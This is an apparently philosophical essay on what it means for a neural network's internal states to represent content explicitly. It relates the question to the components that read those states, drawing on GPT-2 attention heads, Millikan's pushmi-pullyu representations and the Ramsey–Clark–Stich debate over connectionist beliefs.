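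The condition is easiest to meet when the behaviour being explained is the model's choice of token. Almost any state that an earlier attention head responds to then qualifies, because the output head can produce the same token for other reasons. As with the brain, the result depends on which behaviour one chooses to explain.

### Starting from the task

Baker and colleagues accept this dependence. They recommend starting from a task, then identifying the user as whatever process uses the state to perform it. The user is the whole mouse when the task is to get through a maze, but one area of the brain when the task is to recognize a face. A user can also be outside the system that has the representation. For example, a bird that pretends to be injured exploits a predator's representation of it as easy prey.

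An outside user can change what a state represents. A security system might use a person's brain waves as a signature, whatever they represent for the brain. Baker and colleagues suggest that a baby's distress, which by itself may represent only the baby's condition, also represents a need for help within the larger system of baby and parent. Similarly, a company's monitor could use a pattern in a language model as a sign of cheating, even though the pattern has another role inside the model.

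On this approach, the user for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" is the whole network if the task is to answer the sum, and a few later components if the task is to double 21. This removes the need to find one correct size, provided that any claim about explicitness includes the reader. Three of the examples used so far show how the verdict changes with size, assuming that each reader has suitable weights:

| State | Proposition | One neuron | One feed-forward layer | Whole network |
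|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, b, ab)$ | exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1 | explicit | explicit | explicit |
| $(a, b)$ | exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1 | not explicit | explicit | explicit |
| the text of the sum | the answer is 49 | not explicit | not explicit | explicit |

The table suggests a way to keep the ordinary idea that some contents are more explicit than others. The smaller the reader that can recover a content, the more explicit the content is. "Explicit for the whole network" is then the weakest such claim, little more than a claim about what the network can do.

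Readers can't all be ranked by size, because they differ in kind. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so it can't compare two words in a text however many neurons it has. A single attention head can make that comparison, but it can't compute some of the complicated functions of one vector that a feed-forward layer can. A given content may therefore have several small readers of different kinds and no single smallest one.

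### One state, two readings

Naming the reader is a further problem when two components use the same state differently. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes alarm calls that get louder as a threat gets closer. The relation between louder and softer calls has a role in communication if the animals that hear them respond to loudness, but it is "present, but unused" if they respond only to whether there was a call. Similarly, in a system of signs made from the letters *a* and *b*, the order of the letters does not matter if the receiver responds only to their ratio.

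Planer and Godfrey-Smith classify a whole system of signs in this way, but the idea can be extended to a mixed audience. Suppose some animals respond to a call's loudness and others don't. The distance of the threat is then explicit for the first group but not for the second, although both hear the same call. This creates no conflict, since the second group just gets less information from the call.

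GPT-2's response to "All's fair in love and" is a harder case. Both the output head and the attention head L10H7 respond to an internal state that favours "love" as the next word, but the output head makes "love" more probable, while L10H7 lowers its score. Suppose the state gives "love" a lead of 2 logits over the only alternative, for a probability of 0.88. If L10H7 reduces that lead by 0.6, the probability falls to 0.80. There are three main options for what the state represents.

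On one view, a state read by both the output head and L10H7 has two contents, just as a single call could mean different things to two troops of monkeys. Relative to the output head, its content is that "love" comes next, and relative to L10H7, it is that earlier layers have overrated "love". When the next word is "war", the state is false for the output head and true for L10H7, which isn't a contradiction because the propositions differ.

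Alternatively, the whole system could determine a single content. The combined effect of both components is a probability of 0.80, so the state would represent that "love" has about an 80% chance of coming next. How training works gives this view some support. If $x$ is the state, $x_r$ is the copy that reader $r$ receives, and $L$ is the error, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_r \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_r}$$

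Training uses only this sum to adjust the components that produce the state, so it doesn't tune them to the output head on some occasions and to L10H7 on others. If a producer's function helps determine content, as Neander and Shea hold, it is hard to see how these components could have the function of producing a separate message for each reader.

On the whole-system view, however, the state would have no content if L10H7 reduced the lead by exactly 2, because changing the state would then make no difference to the output. This is odd, since two components would still respond to the state strongly and reliably. An experimenter who looked only at the model's output would also wrongly conclude that nothing reads the state.

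The remaining option, that a state with conflicting readers represents nothing, seems too strict. It would mean that a monkey's alarm call stopped representing leopards as soon as another species learned to use it to find monkeys. A possible reason for it is that a representation should stand for the same thing wherever it is used, as a word does in an argument. That requirement is reasonable for the parts of an inference, but it seems too strong for representation in general.

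The view with two contents seems the most natural for components that training has given different jobs, though it has a drawback, as the argument about the producer shows. All three views fit the same facts about explicitness. Both the output head and L10H7 can distinguish states that favour "love" from states that don't, but they respond differently.

### Describing and directing

Some apparent conflicts may instead arise because a single representation both describes a situation and directs a response. In "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995), named after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, Millikan argues that the simplest representations do both. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that food is here and that they should come and eat. The call is one representation rather than a description joined to a command, because the chicks don't first learn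 a fact and then decide what to do about it. Similarly, a honey bee's dance both indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

The inhibition signal in GPT-2 fits this description well, so people can describe it as a fact about which name is repeated or as an instruction to avoid that name without disagreeing. But this doesn't resolve the case of L10H7, because a pushmi-pullyu representation serves as both fact and instruction for a single consumer, whereas the output head and L10H7 respond in opposite ways to the same state.

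Millikan thinks purely descriptive representations are more sophisticated than pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a particular response to it. Purely descriptive ones affect behaviour only when the creature combines them with other representations, including ones of what it wants. A person who believes there is food in the kitchen might go there to eat, send a guest there, or close the door to keep the dog out. If this is right, the number of readers helps determine what kind of representation a state is, as well as whether it is explicit. A state with one reader that always does the same thing with it is probably a pushmi-pullyu representation, whereas a state that many components combine with different information, for different purposes, is closer to a belief.

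### Whether relativity makes explicitness subjective

Whether a proposition is explicit can depend on the reader without being a matter of opinion, just as whether grass is digestible depends on whether a cow or a person eats it. A head's value matrix either separates the vectors for capitals from those for other cities or it doesn't. Two researchers who pick the same head, vectors and proposition, and agree on how good the separation has to be, should get the same answer.

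A stronger objection is that the researcher chooses the reader. With more than $10^{47}$ combinations available, a researcher who wants a content to be explicit can often find one that recovers it. This is a real danger in practice when the researcher chooses the reader after seeing the result. But once the reader is part of the claim, "explicit for this head" and "not explicit for this neuron" can both be true, and no choice of reader makes either false. The researcher's interests affect only which of the two is worth reporting.

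The objection works better against claims about users. Baker and colleagues call their notion of a user deflationary, since it requires only that a process take up the state and perform the task. The notion is flexible because one can describe a system as performing many tasks. Someone who wants a stricter notion can require that producer and consumer have shaped each other. In the models that Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss, sender and receiver each keep behaving as they do because of how the other behaves. A probe fails this test however accurate it is, because it didn't exist during the network's training.

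### Clusters of hidden states

A similar dispute arose over the 1990 argument that some neural networks contain nothing like separate beliefs. Andy Clark replied by pointing to patterns in the activity of hidden units. The best-known example was NETtalk, a 1987 network with 80 hidden units that learned to pronounce English text. Its designers averaged the hidden activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the averages by similarity. The vowels fell into one large cluster and the consonants into another. Clark took this to suggest that a network could have distinct states at a higher level of description, even if no single unit or weight corresponded to any of them.

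William Ramsey, one of the three philosophers who made the original argument, took the opposite view in "Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?" (1997). According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Ramsey's view was that the notion of representation plays no real explanatory role in connectionist theories. Applied to clusters, the complaint is that the analyst groups the vectors, while the network only multiplies and adds. *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), compares representations in newer theories of the mind to the celestial spheres, which held the stars in place in Ptolemy's astronomy and which Copernicus kept although his system no longer needed them. Ramsey complains that "representation" now often means little more than an "inner" or "causally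 relevant" state.

A small example shows why Ramsey's complaint about clusters has some force and how one could answer it. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each read by one output unit that fires when the hidden unit's value is above 0.5.

| Input | Hidden activity | Cluster | Output unit 1 | Output unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.1) | lower | silent | silent |
| B | (0.6, 0.1) | lower | fires | silent |
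| C | (0.4, 0.9) | upper | silent | fires |
| D | (0.6, 0.9) | upper | fires | fires |

A and B are 0.2 apart, while A and C are 0.8 apart, so an analyst who groups the vectors by distance will put A with B and C with D. Output unit 2 makes the same division. Output unit 1 instead groups A with C and B with D, so it doesn't use the clusters. Whether only the analyst uses the clusters therefore depends on the weights of whatever reads the hidden units, and the cluster diagram doesn't show those weights.

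Readers also help with a difficulty that Stich describes, which is that some networks can seem to have no stable representation of anything. In a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word, every occurrence of a word produced a slightly different internal state, because the state also reflected the context. Similarly, a network that Paul Smolensky discussed had no single state for coffee, only states for coffee in various situations. But a component whose weights ignore the parts that vary with context will treat all the coffee states alike. In Millikan's terms, the component marks them as being about the same thing. If no component does this, the network has only a family of loosely related states, as the critics claim.

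### Too few beliefs or too many

If researchers found a head that reads one direction and ignores others, and confirmed this by changing only what that head receives, they would answer part of the 1990 argument. Common sense holds that there is a fact about which belief led Clouseau to suspect the butler. If a network represented the propositions about the hotel and the train along different directions, and the component that drew the conclusion responded to only one of them on that occasion, there would also be a fact about which proposition led the network to its conclusion.

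Ramsey and colleagues' other point, that beliefs outlast patterns of activity, still applies in part. While a transformer writes, it normally keeps the keys and values computed at earlier positions, and heads at later positions can read them hundreds of words afterwards. Godfrey-Smith suggests in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* that memory in general can be seen as messages from an earlier self to a later one, and the stored keys and values fit this idea well. But they last only as long as the text remains available to the model. Between conversations, the model's knowledge of Paris is in its weights, and finding a reader for a temporary state doesn't make that knowledge any more separable.

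There is also the opposite problem of too many states. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and 144 heads, and the same proposition might be explicit in different forms for many of them. When Anthropic's researchers changed the form in which Claude represented the language of a Spanish passage, the model called the passage French but still continued it in Spanish. We ordinarily expect one belief about the language to guide both what a person says about the passage and how they continue it. The model seems to have at least two states with different readers, and neither does everything we would expect of that belief. Finding the readers shows that the network contains discrete states with something like propositional content, but those states may be too specialised to be beliefs.

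A state with many different readers would be a better candidate, for the reason Millikan's account of description suggests. Othello-GPT's record of the board is the nearest example so far, because changing one square in it affects the model's predictions for moves elsewhere on the board. But this evidence is about the rest of the network as a whole, so the record might have many readers, or only a few whose results the other components use.

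Clark's other reply to the 1990 argument would make the number of states matter much less. As Stich reports it, Clark holds that common sense makes no claim about inner mechanisms. On this view, to say that someone grasps a concept is to credit them with an overall skill, which may depend on unrelated smaller skills. The model could then believe that the passage is Spanish despite having two ways of handling Spanish, as long as they usually work together. Clark is also prepared to deny that beliefs straightforwardly cause behaviour. This is a large concession because it gives up one of the features that made Clouseau's case seem so clear.

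Clark adds two conditions to rule out cases such as a robot that runs on an enormous look-up table. A thinker must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich replies that a cat probably can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet many people are sure that cats have beliefs. Stich also objects that philosophers on both sides, including Stich, had been making claims about what common sense says about belief without doing the empirical work to find out. Examining a network's readers can't settle what common sense says, and Stich isn't convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on it.
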